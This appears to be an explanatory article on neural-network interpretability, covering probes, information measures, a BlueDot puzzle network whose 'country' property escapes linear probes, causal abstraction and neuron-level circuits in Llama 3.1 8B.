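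| Property copied from the trained layer | Usual effect on R² | Networks with this effect |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors | higher | 11 of 13 |
| Singular values | lower | 13 of 13 |
| How often each channel is active | lower | 13 of 13 |
| Scale and shift of the batch normalisation | lower | 9 of 10 |

In ResNet50, the average difference in R² between trained and random weights was only -0.003. But copying the singular vectors raised R² by 0.035, while copying the singular values lowered it by 0.021 and copying the activity rates lowered it by 0.022. Training seems to make the layer respond to directions that carry more of the input's variance, but also pass them on less evenly and activate its channels less often.

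Spiridonov and colleagues count a property as explaining a network's difference if copying it removes at least half of the squared difference, summed over layers. Activity rates did this in AlexNet and SqueezeNet, batch normalisation in DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0, and singular vectors in MobileNetV2. No property did so in the other four ImageNet networks. They tried up to eight properties or combinations per network, so some of these results could be due to chance. The properties also interact, and copying them one at a time cannot show how.

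### How far the scores depend on the decoder

To check the linear decoder, Spiridonov and colleagues added a network with one hidden layer, up to 16 times as wide as the layer's output. It started from the linear solution, so it could only add to what the linear decoder found. In layers without effective compression, widening the decoder didn't help. In most of the others, R² was still rising between the second-widest decoder and the widest, so the linear scores are lower bounds on what a better decoder could recover.

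The comparison with random weights was more robust. The difference kept the same sign in 18 of 20 cases when the widest decoder replaced the linear one. Another check is harder to interpret, because decoders trained on shuffled targets should score about zero on new patches but averaged an R² of 0.12 at the widest setting.

R² also differs from the amount of information in a layer. The XOR output carries one bit about the input, but even the best decoder has an R² of 0, because the two inputs that produce each output average to (0.5, 0.5). In real layers, R² gives more weight to directions with large variance, while directions with very little variance can still add to the information. Spiridonov and colleagues calculated R² and information exactly for a simplified model of four ResNet18 layers, with Gaussian inputs and a small amount of noise. In one layer, the trained filters carried 206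 bits and random filters carried 261. In two later layers, the trained filters again carried less information than random ones but gave better reconstructions when the noise was low.

Another test used 3 × 3 patches of black and white pixels, for which the exact information is also easy to calculate. The linear decoder's R² had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the information retained. But when encoders trained on a task were compared with random ones, the difference in R² had the same sign as the difference in information in only 68% of pairs, compared with 90% for the best possible decoder. This comparison is the most similar to the one between trained and random layers in the nine networks, so the results for those networks are good evidence about linear reconstruction but much weaker evidence about information.

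### The information bottleneck dispute

Researchers first measured what layers retain in order to test a theory of why deep learning works. According to the information bottleneck theory, a good representation T keeps what it needs to predict the label Y and discards everything else about the input X. In symbols, it maximises

I(T; Y) - β I(X; T),

where I is mutual information and β sets the cost of each bit kept about the input. This is the theory behind Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's claim that training first fits the data and then compresses the input. They argued that the compression helps the network generalise.

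As explained in the first section, I(X; T) has no useful value in a typical deterministic network. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes that for continuous inputs and activation functions such as tanh, I(X; T) is infinite whatever the weights. Sorting hidden values into bins gives a finite number, but that number depends on how the bins are chosen.

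Binning can make even a single unit, h = tanh(wx), appear to compress its input. Let x be spread evenly between -1 and 1, and sort h into four bins of equal width over the same range. With w = 1, the bins are almost equally full, and the estimated information about x is 1.99 bits. With w = 10, most values of h lie close to -1 or 1, and the estimate falls to 1.31 bits. In both cases, different inputs still give different outputs. A tanh layer can therefore appear to compress its input if training increases the weights. A ReLU has no upper limit near which values can gather, which helps explain why Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase with it.

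Later work has weakened the link between compression and generalisation. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) avoids the infinite values by studying binary networks, and concludes that compression does not necessarily indicate better generalisation. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) describes ReLU networks that generalise well without a compression phase. It also proposes a different measure, under which clear compression phases appear in many cases where the standard measure shows none, but needing a new measure to find compression makes the theory harder to refute.

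Another problem would remain even with better estimates. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) points out that if a network makes no errors, every hidden layer still holds all the information about the label. The layers then differ in how much they compress the input but not in how well they could predict the label, so there is no trade-off between compression and prediction. In the XOR network, information about the input falls from 2 bits to 1.5 and then to 1, while information about the answer stays at 1 bit.

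### How strong a probe should be

A probe with its own hidden layers can compute a property that the network never computed. In an extreme case, a probe with two ReLU hidden units could take the XOR inputs and learn the whole XOR network. Its perfect score would show only that the answer can be computed from the inputs.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a test for this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict a word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model that gives each word in a sentence a vector that depends on its context. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and used the same tag every time the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

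| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The wide probe gains 0.1 percentage points on the real task and 21.6 on random tags. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the extra accuracy may come from the probe rather than from ELMo, and they recommend using selectivity when designing and interpreting probes.

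But the XOR network shows that selectivity also depends on the representation. There are 16 ways to label the four inputs with zeros and ones. A linear probe on x can fit 14 of them perfectly and gets three of four inputs right on the other two, for an average accuracy of 96.9%. A probe on the hidden layer can perfectly fit only the eight that give (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same label, and it averages 87.5%. Selectivity for XOR rises from -21.9 percentage points at x to 12.5 at the hidden layer. The probe's higher accuracy on XOR accounts for 25 points of this increase, and the other 9.4 come from the hidden layer's loss of information, which makes arbitrary labels harder to fit.

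The same ambiguity affects Hewitt and Liang's comparison of two ELMo layers. The first layer has slightly higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second has higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They point out that the first layer may just make the word easier to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity and another test identified different kinds of probe as the most selective, and attributes the difference to the assumption that a representation cannot help with random labels.

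Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the strongest probe available. If the aim is to measure the information that a representation R holds about a property T, any probe gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) - (the probe's cross-entropy),

where H(T) is the entropy of the property. A better probe has a lower cross-entropy and therefore gives a tighter bound. They also object to penalising memorisation, since knowing a language involves memorising words.

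The bound is correct, but its proof shows that it measures something of limited interest. If a language model never gives two sentences the same vectors, the vectors determine the sentence, so they contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. This would also be true of a model with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe can therefore tell us about language but not about the representations.

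Pimentel and colleagues used probes to estimate how much information about a word's part of speech is in vectors from two language models. fastText gives each word a single fixed vector, while BERT's vectors also depend on context. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. BERT's vectors identify the word, so they must contain at least as much information about its part of speech as the fixed vector does. Yet BERT's estimate was higher in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. The probes had therefore missed some of the information in BERT's vectors, and the estimates partly reflected how easily a probe could learn from them. Pimentel and colleagues call for a precise definition of this "ease of extraction".

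### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition: usable information, which Almudévar and Ortega later used to compare layers. For a family V of allowed predictors, it is the drop in the lowest achievable cross-entropy when the predictors have access to the representation R:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) - H_V(T | R).

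If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear regressions with Gaussian errors of fixed size, usable information equals R² times the variance of the target. The scores of Spiridonov and colleagues therefore measure the information a linear decoder can use, up to a factor that depends on the patches.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which adds no information in the ordinary sense but makes the content available to a reader. For the XOR answer, the amounts are:

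| Stage | Information about the answer | Usable by a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input x | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Pre-activation z | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Hidden vector h | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Output y | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The values are zero because a linear classifier reading x gets its lowest average cross-entropy by predicting a probability of one half for every input, which is no better than ignoring the input. It can get three of the four inputs right, but it then gives the correct answer for the fourth such a low probability that its average cross-entropy is higher.

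Much of the dispute over probe strength thus comes from researchers asking different questions. Finding out what a layer has lost requires the strongest decoder researchers can train, since a weak one may miss information that is still there. A linear probe is a natural choice for finding out what the next layer can easily use, because each unit in that layer starts with a weighted sum of the same hidden values. Choosing V still requires judgement, and measuring usable information does not show whether the network uses what the probe finds, which takes an intervention to test.

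*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends simple probes, control tasks and comparisons with random representations. It also covers description-length probing, which scores a probe by its complexity as well as its accuracy. Other controls depend on the property being probed. *Excess Separability* (2026) uses probes to detect whether a model's training data included the questions of a benchmark. A probe could tell two sets of questions apart by their wording alone, so the method also requires comparing the probe with the best classifier that uses only such surface differences.

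Low accuracy from a linear probe is harder to interpret than high accuracy, because a property can be present without being linearly readable. A stronger probe can help distinguish this case from one where the property is absent. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) found that a linear probe on the image network DINOv3 lost accuracy on the most intense examples of a physical process. A probe with a hidden layer and a small transformer also did worse on those examples, so the linear probe's simplicity was not the only cause. By contrast, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences in several languages more accurately than comparable linear probes.

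## A text classifier with one property that linear probes miss

A linear probe may do no better than guessing on a property that the network predicts almost perfectly. In its 2026 competition *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, asked people to work out how one such network stores the property.

The network reads a short text and predicts eight yes-or-no properties: whether the text mentions a number, a colour, a food, a country, a person or a part of the body, whether it is a question, and whether its sentiment is positive. For example, "Is sushi from Japan?" mentions a food and a country and is a question. A fixed language model called MiniLM turns the text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer ReLU network computes eight separate probabilities from them. It predicts each property correctly more than 95% of the time. BlueDot told entrants that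 after one of the network's layers, seven of the properties each have a direction and one does not. That layer is the second hidden layer, which has 64 units.

For each property, one solver trained a linear probe (logistic regression) and a small network with one hidden layer on this layer's hidden vectors. The solver compared the two probes by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As the score threshold is lowered, this curve plots the share of texts with the property that score above it against the share of texts without the property that do. The AUC equals the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it. An AUC of 1 means that every such pair is in the right order, and guessing gives 0.5. If 90% of texts lack a property, a probe that always answers "no" is 90% accurate but has an AUC of only 0.5.

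For seven properties, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.995. For country, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.487 and the nonlinear one 0.987.

### The search for the encoding

The solver first tested whether country was a combination of other properties, such as the XOR of food and person (one or the other but not both). A linear probe can read two properties perfectly and still fail to read their XOR. The solver compared the country labels with the XOR, AND and OR of each of the 21 pairs of the other seven properties. The best of these 63 combinations agreed with the labels on 51.2% of the texts, which is about chance.

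A plot of the first principal components was more useful, because it showed texts that mention a country near the middle of the cloud and the others further out. The solver then assigned each text to the class whose average hidden vector was closer. This was right only 49.5% of the time, and the solver concluded that the country texts do not form a single cluster. The low accuracy does not support that conclusion, because the method would also fail on a compact ball of country texts inside a shell of other texts, where the ball and the shell have the same average. The method is itself a linear probe, since the points equally far from two averages form a flat boundary. The length of the hidden vector separated the classes better, with an AUC of 0.79 when texts were ranked from shortest vector to longest.

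Next came a quadratic probe,

s(p) = p^T A p + w^T p + b,

where p holds a text's coordinates along the first eight principal components and A is a symmetric matrix. Logistic regression can fit this too, if it receives the squares and products of the coordinates as extra inputs. Eight coordinates give 36 of these, compared with 2,080 for all 64 units. The AUC rose to 0.973. With only two components it was 0.86, and with 12 it was about 0.99.

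The eigenvectors q_i and eigenvalues λ_i of A show what shape the probe has found, since

p^T A p = λ_1 (q_1 · p)² + ... + λ_8 (q_8 · p)².

A negative eigenvalue lowers the score as a text moves away from zero in either direction along its axis, and a positive one raises it. If all eight eigenvalues had the same sign, the boundary would be an ellipsoid, but seven were negative and one was positive. The largest in magnitude, -8.47, was more than three times the size of the next. An eigenvalue's size also depends on how widely the texts spread along its axis, so it is not a reliable measure of importance, but the axis with the largest eigenvalue gave an AUC of 0.944 on its own.

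The solver compared the axis with the directions that the linear probes had found for the other properties. Its cosine similarity with the food direction was 0.87, and no other similarity exceeded 0.4 in absolute value. Squared position along the food direction predicted country even better than the original axis did, with an AUC of 0.976. The sign of a text's position along the food direction therefore indicates the food property, and its distance from zero indicates the country property, with country texts closer to zero.

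The two properties are unrelated in the data. Among 1,500 texts, each of the four combinations of food and country occurs between 365 and 386 times.

### How the next layer reads a distance

Let t be a text's position on the food axis, and suppose that t is 3 or 1 for texts that mention food and -1 or -3 for the rest, with the country texts at 1 and -1. No linear probe on t can separate the country texts from the others, because the others lie on both sides of them, as with the three strips in the previous section. Ranking the texts by t puts exactly half of the pairs in the right order, for an AUC of 0.5. A threshold between -3 and -1 would still classify three of the four positions correctly. Logistic regression does not find this threshold because, as with XOR, predicting a probability of one half everywhere gives the lowest cross-entropy.

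The next layer can do more, because it applies a ReLU to each of several weighted sums. Two units with opposite weights compute u1 = ReLU(t) and u2 = ReLU(-t), and their sum is |t|:

| Text mentions | t | u1 | u2 | Food score, u1 - u2 | Country score, 2 - u1 - u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | -1 |
| food and a country | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a country | -1 | 0 | 1 | -1 | 1 |
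| neither | -3 | 0 | 3 | -3 | -1 |

Both scores are weighted sums of u1 and u2 plus a constant, so a linear probe one layer later could read both properties.

The real network seems to encode country in a plane. A second solver trained a probe that had to predict country from only two weighted sums of the 64 units. It was right 97.3% of the time, about as often as a probe that used the whole layer. In this plane, distance from the centre gives country, and direction from the centre gives food and sentiment. A single axis through the centre captures most of the pattern, which is why the first solver's analysis worked so well. In the next layer, the 16 units that matter most for country each switch on when a point crosses a line on one side of the centre. The lines face in different directions, so the units' combined value grows as the point moves away from the centre in any direction.

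To check that the network uses this distance, the second solver changed it while keeping the rest of the hidden vector fixed. Moving texts without a country towards the centre changed the network's answer on country in 82.1% of cases, and moving country texts outwards changed it in 99.2%. The other seven answers changed about 1% of the time. Giving every text the same average position in the plane reduced accuracy on country to 50.1%, but lowered accuracy on the other properties by at most about two percentage points. The network must also store food and sentiment somewhere outside the plane.

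The result depends on recording the hidden values after the ReLU. Before the ReLU, a linear probe predicts country easily, mainly from 53 units whose pre-activations are negative for almost every text. Those units alone give 98.1% accuracy, but the ReLU sets their negative values to zero, and the other 11 units give only 47.6%. Distance from the centre predicts country with 93.1% accuracy before the ReLU and 94.8% after it, so the ReLU removes the linear encoding of country but preserves the encoding by distance.

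The solver suspected that the network had been trained to defeat linear probes at this layer. BlueDot presents the network as an exception to how most networks represent features, so it shows that such an encoding is possible but not that it is common. Entrants also trained their own networks with other encodings that linear probes miss.

### What a failed probe rules out

If a linear probe fails to find a property at one layer, the property can't be read out linearly there. The layer may still encode it nonlinearly, and later layers may still use it.

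A linear probe can also fail only partially. Lutterbach, Hoy and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature Mismatch and Local Errors in Galaxy Property Estimation*, fitted linear probes to the representations of galaxies in five pretrained networks. They attribute some of the probes' errors to the hidden vectors lying on a curved surface, where a linear probe can make systematic errors even if the layer contains all the information needed for the prediction.

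A linear probe's success is also ambiguous evidence. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two numbers through a random nonlinear network and found that a linear readout recovered them almost perfectly once the network had about 100 outputs. They then ran the regression backwards, predicting the features from the two numbers. With 1,024 features, this reverse R² was 0.99 for a network trained with weight decay and about 0.2 for the random one. Six pretrained image networks fell between the two. A low reverse R² means that the two numbers explain little of the layer's variance, but the network may still use them, as the plots of hidden layers showed.

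Quadratic probes, like probes with hidden layers, can do some of the computation themselves. For example, x1 + x2 - 2x1x2 computes XOR directly from the raw inputs. The readout in the puzzle is much more constrained. Its direction comes from the food labels, and squaring the position adds no parameters that could be fitted to the country labels, so it cannot have memorised them. Its score of 0.976 is therefore stronger evidence than the nonlinear probe's 0.987, although only the interventions show that the network uses the distance.

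### Maps that match any algorithm

Interventions raise the same problem, because a researcher has to choose what to change in the hidden vector. One approach, causal abstraction, tests whether a network implements a given algorithm by making matching changes to both. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with four binary inputs. The algorithm checks whether x1 = x2 and whether x3 = x4, then whether the two answers agree. The network's first layer contains the units ReLU(x1 - x2) and ReLU(x2 - x1), as in the puzzle. These two units have the same value exactly when x1 = x2, so the pair corresponds to the algorithm's first intermediate answer.

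In most networks, no one knows in advance which units play which role. Researchers therefore train an invertible map that turns the hidden vector into new coordinates, and assign some of them to a variable in the algorithm. The test then works as follows:

1. Run the network on two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Convert both hidden vectors with the map.
3. Replace the variable's coordinates in the base with those from the source.
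4. Undo the map and run the rest of the network.
5. Check whether the output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement.

The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Many researchers allow only linear maps, which can be too strict. In the simplified puzzle layer, suppose the base is a text with food and no country (t = 3), and the source is a text with a country and no food (t = -1). Transferring only the country property should give t = 1, but copying t gives -1, which also changes the food property. A nonlinear map that separates the sign of t from its size can copy the size alone.

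Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that unrestricted maps make the test meaningless. Any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network under five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same hidden vector.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden vector that produces it.
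- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

If every input has its own hidden vector, a sufficiently complicated map can act as a lookup table. It can identify both inputs in each swap and send the result to a hidden vector that produces the required output. The XOR network fails the second condition because it gives two of its inputs the same hidden vector. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy it.

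Their experiments show that training can find such maps. The first experiment repeated the equality task with a block of four numbers in place of each binary input. With linear maps, an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately matched the trained network much less well in the third layer than in the first. This difference disappeared when the map was an invertible neural network. The most complex maps reached over 80% even on networks with random weights. But another algorithm, which first copies one whole block, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, so the theorem's perfect map may exist but be hard to learn.

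The second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models. The models had to name the recipient at the end of a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. The algorithm's variable records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B before the blank. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps also matched the algorithm to models with 31 million and 70 million. They even matched it perfectly to untrained models of every size. With linear maps, the quality of the match followed the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy much more closely during training.

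The nonlinear maps did match poorly in one test, where the sentences used names that had not appeared in the maps' training data. The theorem guarantees that a map exists for a given set of inputs, but not that a map learned from a sample will work on other inputs. Testing on new inputs can therefore reveal that a map has memorised its answers, though Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be allowed to be.

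### Linear maps can also mislead

A match found with a linear map may still be unfaithful. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that controls the output.

Suppose a language model has a unit g that is -1 after "the man" and 1 after "the woman", and that no later layer uses. Another unit, n, makes the next verb plural when it is positive, and it is -1 after both phrases. In the new coordinates a = g and b = n - g, "the man" is (-1, 0) and "the woman" is (1, -2). Replacing the value of a for "the man" with its value for "the woman" gives (1, 0), which converts back to g = 1 and n = 1. The next verb is now plural, which makes it look as if the model made verbs agree with gender.

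Sutter and colleagues found a map of this kind for gender and verb number in a Pythia model, and another in Llama 3.1 8B for a more plausible variable, the digit carried in two-digit addition. Removing the two dimensions they had found with the second map lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. They conclude that these dimensions can control the answer but that addition does not need them, although other parts of a model sometimes compensate for what is removed. In the puzzle, by contrast, removing the plane reduces accuracy on country to chance.

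### Probes for curved representations

The probe in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) is still linear in the hidden vector, but the function of a concept that it predicts is not fixed in advance.

Suppose a layer stores the time of year as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). No linear readout gives θ itself, because the angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0 at New Year while the point hardly moves. But two linear readouts give cos θ and sin θ exactly. Modell's Manifold Probe finds such functions by minimising

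Σ (f(z_i) - w · h_i - b)² + λ_w ‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f''(z)² dz,

where z_i is the concept's value for input i and h_i is the hidden vector. The last term penalises functions that bend sharply. The function f must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data, since otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. Each further function must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A second regression then finds the direction in the layer that goes with each function, and together these directions trace a curve or a surface.

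Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. In layer 16, the easiest function to predict was close to the release year, which an ordinary linear probe also finds. The probe also found other functions, five of which, suitably rotated, roughly pick out separate decades. Their R² on new works was between 0.34 and 0.44, so the separation is far from clean.

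Modell then added vectors from the fitted curve to the model's hidden vectors, which shifted its answers about release dates towards chosen years. This worked best around layers 8 and 14 and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. The intervention shows that the curve can control the answer, but a parasite feature can do that too. Removing the curve's dimensions would be a stricter test.

The extra flexibility helps only when a concept has more than two values. For a yes-or-no property, the conditions on f fix f's two values except for their sign, so the method becomes an ordinary linear probe and would also miss the country property in BlueDot's network.

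## A grammar task in Llama, read before and after the block's last linear map

In the puzzle network, a linear probe could find the country property before a ReLU but not after it. In a language model, researchers face a similar choice one step later, because they can read the hidden values before or after another matrix, whose output goes to the rest of the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers looked for a small set of values that makes a verb agree with its subject. The set was about 100 times smaller when they used the hidden units than when they used the matrix's output.

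### The feedforward block of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds two vectors to it:

r_l = r_(l-1) + a_l + m_l

The attention output a_l brings in information from other tokens. The feedforward block, or MLP, then computes m_l from one token's vector alone:

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

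m = W_down h

Here x is the stream after a normalisation step, and ⊙ multiplies matching coordinates. SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(-z)) is a smooth function similar to the ReLU. In Llama 3.1 8B, x and m each have 4,096 coordinates, and h has 14,336. The hidden units are the coordinates of h, and the model's 32 layers have 458,752 of them in total.

The first factor acts as a gate on the second. If the two weighted sums for a unit are 3 and -2, its value is 2.86 × (-2) = -5.7. If the first sum is -6 instead, the gate is almost closed and the value is 0.03.

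A unit can therefore be negative, unlike a ReLU unit, and the block has no linear regions in which it acts as a single affine map. As with any skip connection, later layers also receive information that bypasses the hidden units, and attention can add information from other tokens.

### The privileged basis

Let w_j be column j of W_down. The block's output is then

m = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + ...,

so each hidden unit adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream.

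The coordinates of the stream are arbitrary. If we rotate every vector the model adds to the stream, and undo the rotation in every matrix that reads from it, all the coordinates of m change, but the hidden units and the model's outputs stay the same. The normalisation step does not prevent this, because it divides by the vector's size, which a rotation preserves, and we can fold the step's learned weights into the next matrix.

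The same trick fails for h. The SiLU and the product act on each coordinate separately, so in general only reordering and rescaling the units preserve the function, as in the rescaled image classifiers. (Here the scale can be negative, because the second factor in the product is linear.) The architecture thus singles out the hidden units as a coordinate system, which makes them a privileged basis. This makes training more likely to align useful features with single units but does not guarantee it.

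A block with two hidden units and two outputs shows the problem with intervening on output coordinates. Let the units' output vectors be w_1 = (0.6, 0.8) and w_2 = (-0.8, 0.6). If h = (5, 0), the output is (3, 4), so one active unit makes both output coordinates nonzero. Setting the first output coordinate to zero gives (0, 4), which is the output for h = (3.2, 2.4). An edit intended to remove one thing is therefore equivalent to weakening the first unit and activating the second.

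### Choosing between "is" and "are"

Arora and colleagues used a standard benchmark with four kinds of sentence. Each example has a partner in which the subject's number, and so the verb, is different:

| Original | Verb | Partner | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
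| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

They measured the model's preference, d, as its score for the correct verb minus its score for the other form. For each kind of sentence, the procedure was:

1. On 300 pairs, estimate how much each unit contributes to d. A unit counts separately at each token.
2. Keep the k units with the largest contributions. This set is the circuit.
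3. Replace the value of every other unit with its average over the dataset, a step called mean ablation, and run the rest of the model as usual.
4. Measure d on 40 new pairs.

Write d_full for the preference of the intact model, d_none for the preference with every unit ablated, d_circuit for the preference with only the circuit intact, and d_rest for the preference with only the circuit ablated. The two scores are

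faithfulness = (d_circuit - d_none) / (d_full - d_none)

completeness = (d_rest - d_none) / (d_full - d_none).

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. For example, suppose d_full is 5 and d_none is 1. A circuit that gives 4.6 on its own has a faithfulness of 0.9, and if the model without it gives 1.2, its completeness is 0.05. Completeness helps detect backups that the circuit leaves out. If two units do the same job and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them can have a faithfulness of 1, but the model also works without that circuit, so its completeness is 1 as well.

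Circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits with similar scores made of coordinates of the block's output m, even though a block has 3.5 times as many hidden units as output coordinates. The contributions of hidden units have more extreme values, so a few units account for more of the total. These contributions are also spread across the model's layers, while those of the output coordinates are concentrated in the last two layers.

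With a better way of estimating contributions, about 200 hidden units gave nearly perfect scores. In sentences like the one about secretaries, the important units at the subject and the following preposition are mostly in middle layers and encode the noun's number. At the last word before the verb, the important units are in very late layers and encode the verb's form.

The 200 units explain only part of the prediction. The attention layers still work, and the ablated units are held at their average values, which can still carry everything the sentences have in common, such as that a verb comes next. The measure d also does not depend on which verb the model predicts, as long as the form is right.

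The connections between units are much harder to reduce. Among the 1,000 highest-ranked units, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

### Estimating a unit's contribution

Ablating each unit separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients. The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's value in small steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original. It averages the slope of d over these steps and multiplies the average by the total change in the unit's value. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, each with its own gradient calculation.

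The better method, RelP, needs only one. It runs the model normally, then calculates the gradient while holding three kinds of quantity fixed: the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and the factor 1 / (1 + e^(-z)) inside each SiLU. The remaining operations are weighted sums and, in each gated unit, a product of two such sums.

Suppose the two sums in a unit are 2x and 3x, where x is an input, and the fixed factor is 0.88. The unit's value is 0.88 × 2x × 3x, which is 5.28 at x = 1. The slope at that point is 10.56, so multiplying the input by the slope attributes twice the unit's value to the input. RelP corrects this by halving the gradient wherever two such quantities are multiplied, which keeps the total contribution the same from layer to layer.

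The approximation affects only which units enter the circuit, because Arora and colleagues calculated the final scores on the original model. On a separate benchmark that uses whole attention heads and MLPs instead of units, RelP tied with a simpler gradient method for the best average score. Its advantage may therefore depend on working with single units.

### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced a question that seems to require two steps: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions, they kept the 257 units whose estimated contribution was at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next tokens. Using automatic descriptions of what activates each unit, they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

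They then multiplied the values in one group at a time by a number between -4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, in ways that fit the labels. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" units changed the answer to the capital of a different state. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" unit switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

An earlier study found the same six groups in another model by training a replacement for its feedforward blocks. Finding them again without the replacement is good evidence that single units can correspond to steps of the calculation. It is weaker evidence that the steps are so tidy, because people selected the 23 units and chose a multiplier for each group. The labels are also rough. One "Dallas" unit responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" unit responds to words ending in "un".

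### The case against single units

These results were surprising because researchers had long considered most units in language models too mixed to interpret. They call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In one well-known project, GPT-4 described what activates each unit in the much smaller GPT-2. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the descriptions matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 units well (a correlation of at least 0.8) but failed for the vast majority.

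The leading explanation was superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Suppose a layer has four units and must represent six features, A to F. Each feature can activate a different pair of units: A activates units 1 and 2, B activates 1 and 3, C activates 1 and 4, D activates 2 and 3, E activates 2 and 4, and F activates 3 and 4. The next layer can detect A with ReLU(h1 + h2 - 1), and it can detect the other features in the same way.

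| Features present | Hidden vector | Features detected |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0, 0) | A |
| F | (0, 0, 1, 1) | F |
| A and B | (2, 1, 1, 0) | A, B, C, D |
| A and F | (1, 1, 1, 1) | all six |

The code works perfectly as long as only one feature is present at a time, which makes superposition useful for rare features. The code also makes every unit polysemantic. Unit 1, for example, responds to A, B and C, so a researcher who looked at it alone would find no single meaning, although the layer as a whole is well organised.

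### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to recover such features without labels. It encodes a recorded vector x as a longer vector f and then reconstructs x from it:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x - b_pre) + b_enc)

x' = W_dec f + b_pre

Training typically minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of f, which keeps most of f's entries at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature. In the example, an SAE with six features could rewrite (1, 1, 0, 0) as the single feature A. It could not identify the features in (1, 1, 1, 1), which might be A and F, B and E, or C and D. With the detectors above, all six features would be active, and their directions would add up to (3, 3, 3, 3).

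A transcoder has a similar form, but as nuppal (2026) explains in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, it usually receives the input of a feedforward block and learns to reproduce the block's output. Researchers can therefore replace the block with a transcoder and follow connections from one layer's features to another's. In a cross-layer transcoder, the kind used in the earlier study of Dallas, each feature can contribute to the outputs of several later blocks.

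Both methods produce features that are often easier to describe than units, but only approximate the original model. To keep the model working, researchers often add back what the reconstruction missed as an error term, which has no interpretation. Arora and colleagues let SAE circuits include these terms. A learned feature can also split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE, or stop responding in cases that a more specific feature covers.

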